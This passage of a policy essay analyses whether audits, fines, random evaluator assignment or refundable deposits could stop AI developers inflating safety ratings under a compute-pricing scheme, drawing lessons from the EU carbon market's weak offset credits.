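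Europe's carbon market shows how unreliable credits can undermine reliable measurement. Christoph reports that emissions covered by this market have fallen by roughly 47%. But for years companies could meet part of their obligations with offsets, so a power station could report its emissions accurately and still cover some of them with a worthless credit. By 2015 companies had used more than 560 million credits from Joint Implementation, the scheme that included the Russian plants, and Yeo reported that this may have undermined the EU's target by 400 million tonnes. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, concluded that about three quarters of the scheme's credits probably didn't represent additional reductions.

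### Would random audits and rising penalties be enough?

Christoph proposes to deter cheating by making compliance cheaper than evasion. Random audits could probably do this for the compute count, which an auditor can compare with other records.

Audits and fines would achieve less for the safety rating. Suppose auditors re-examine one rating in five, chosen at random, and recognise half of the inflated ones. They would then catch 10% of inflated ratings, and the fine would have to exceed $300 million to outweigh the $30 million gain. A lower initial fine that rises for repeat offences might not deter developers enough. If the first fine were $60 million and it doubled each time, a developer that inflated its rating on ten runs would gain $300 million and pay about $96 million in fines on average.

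Larger fines could close this gap, but the regulator would have to show that a rating was dishonest, which is difficult if competent evaluators might reasonably have chosen anything from 0.6 to 0.8. The developer may not even need to lie. Suppose honest ratings of the same model vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. A developer that consults three evaluators and submits the best rating would gain 0.08 on average, which is worth more than $8 million on a run of 100 units. Assigning the evaluator at random would prevent this.

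A regulator could also narrow the range of multipliers. If the best possible rating were 0.95, a false claim would be worth only $5 million on the same run. But genuine safeguards would earn only $5 million too, so a developer would have no financial reason to adopt ones that cost $10 million.

Christoph argues that imperfect pricing is better than none, and he could be right even if many false claims succeed. Suppose safeguards that cost $10 million always earn a rating of 0.7, while a developer that only pretends to have them gets the same rating half the time and otherwise gets 1.0. The real safeguards are worth $15 million more than the pretence, so a developer that cares only about money would still pay for them. It would not pay for them if pretending worked more than two thirds of the time. Because the carbon auditors approved so many doubtful credits, a regulator should test how often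 evaluators can be fooled before putting a price on their ratings.

Bornstein and Bedi mention another option, in which a developer pays a deposit and gets it back with interest if its model causes no safety problems for a set period. Nobody would have to rate the model in advance. But a catastrophe that is unlikely in any one year probably wouldn't happen before the developer got its money back, and the developer would have a reason to hide smaller incidents in the meantime.
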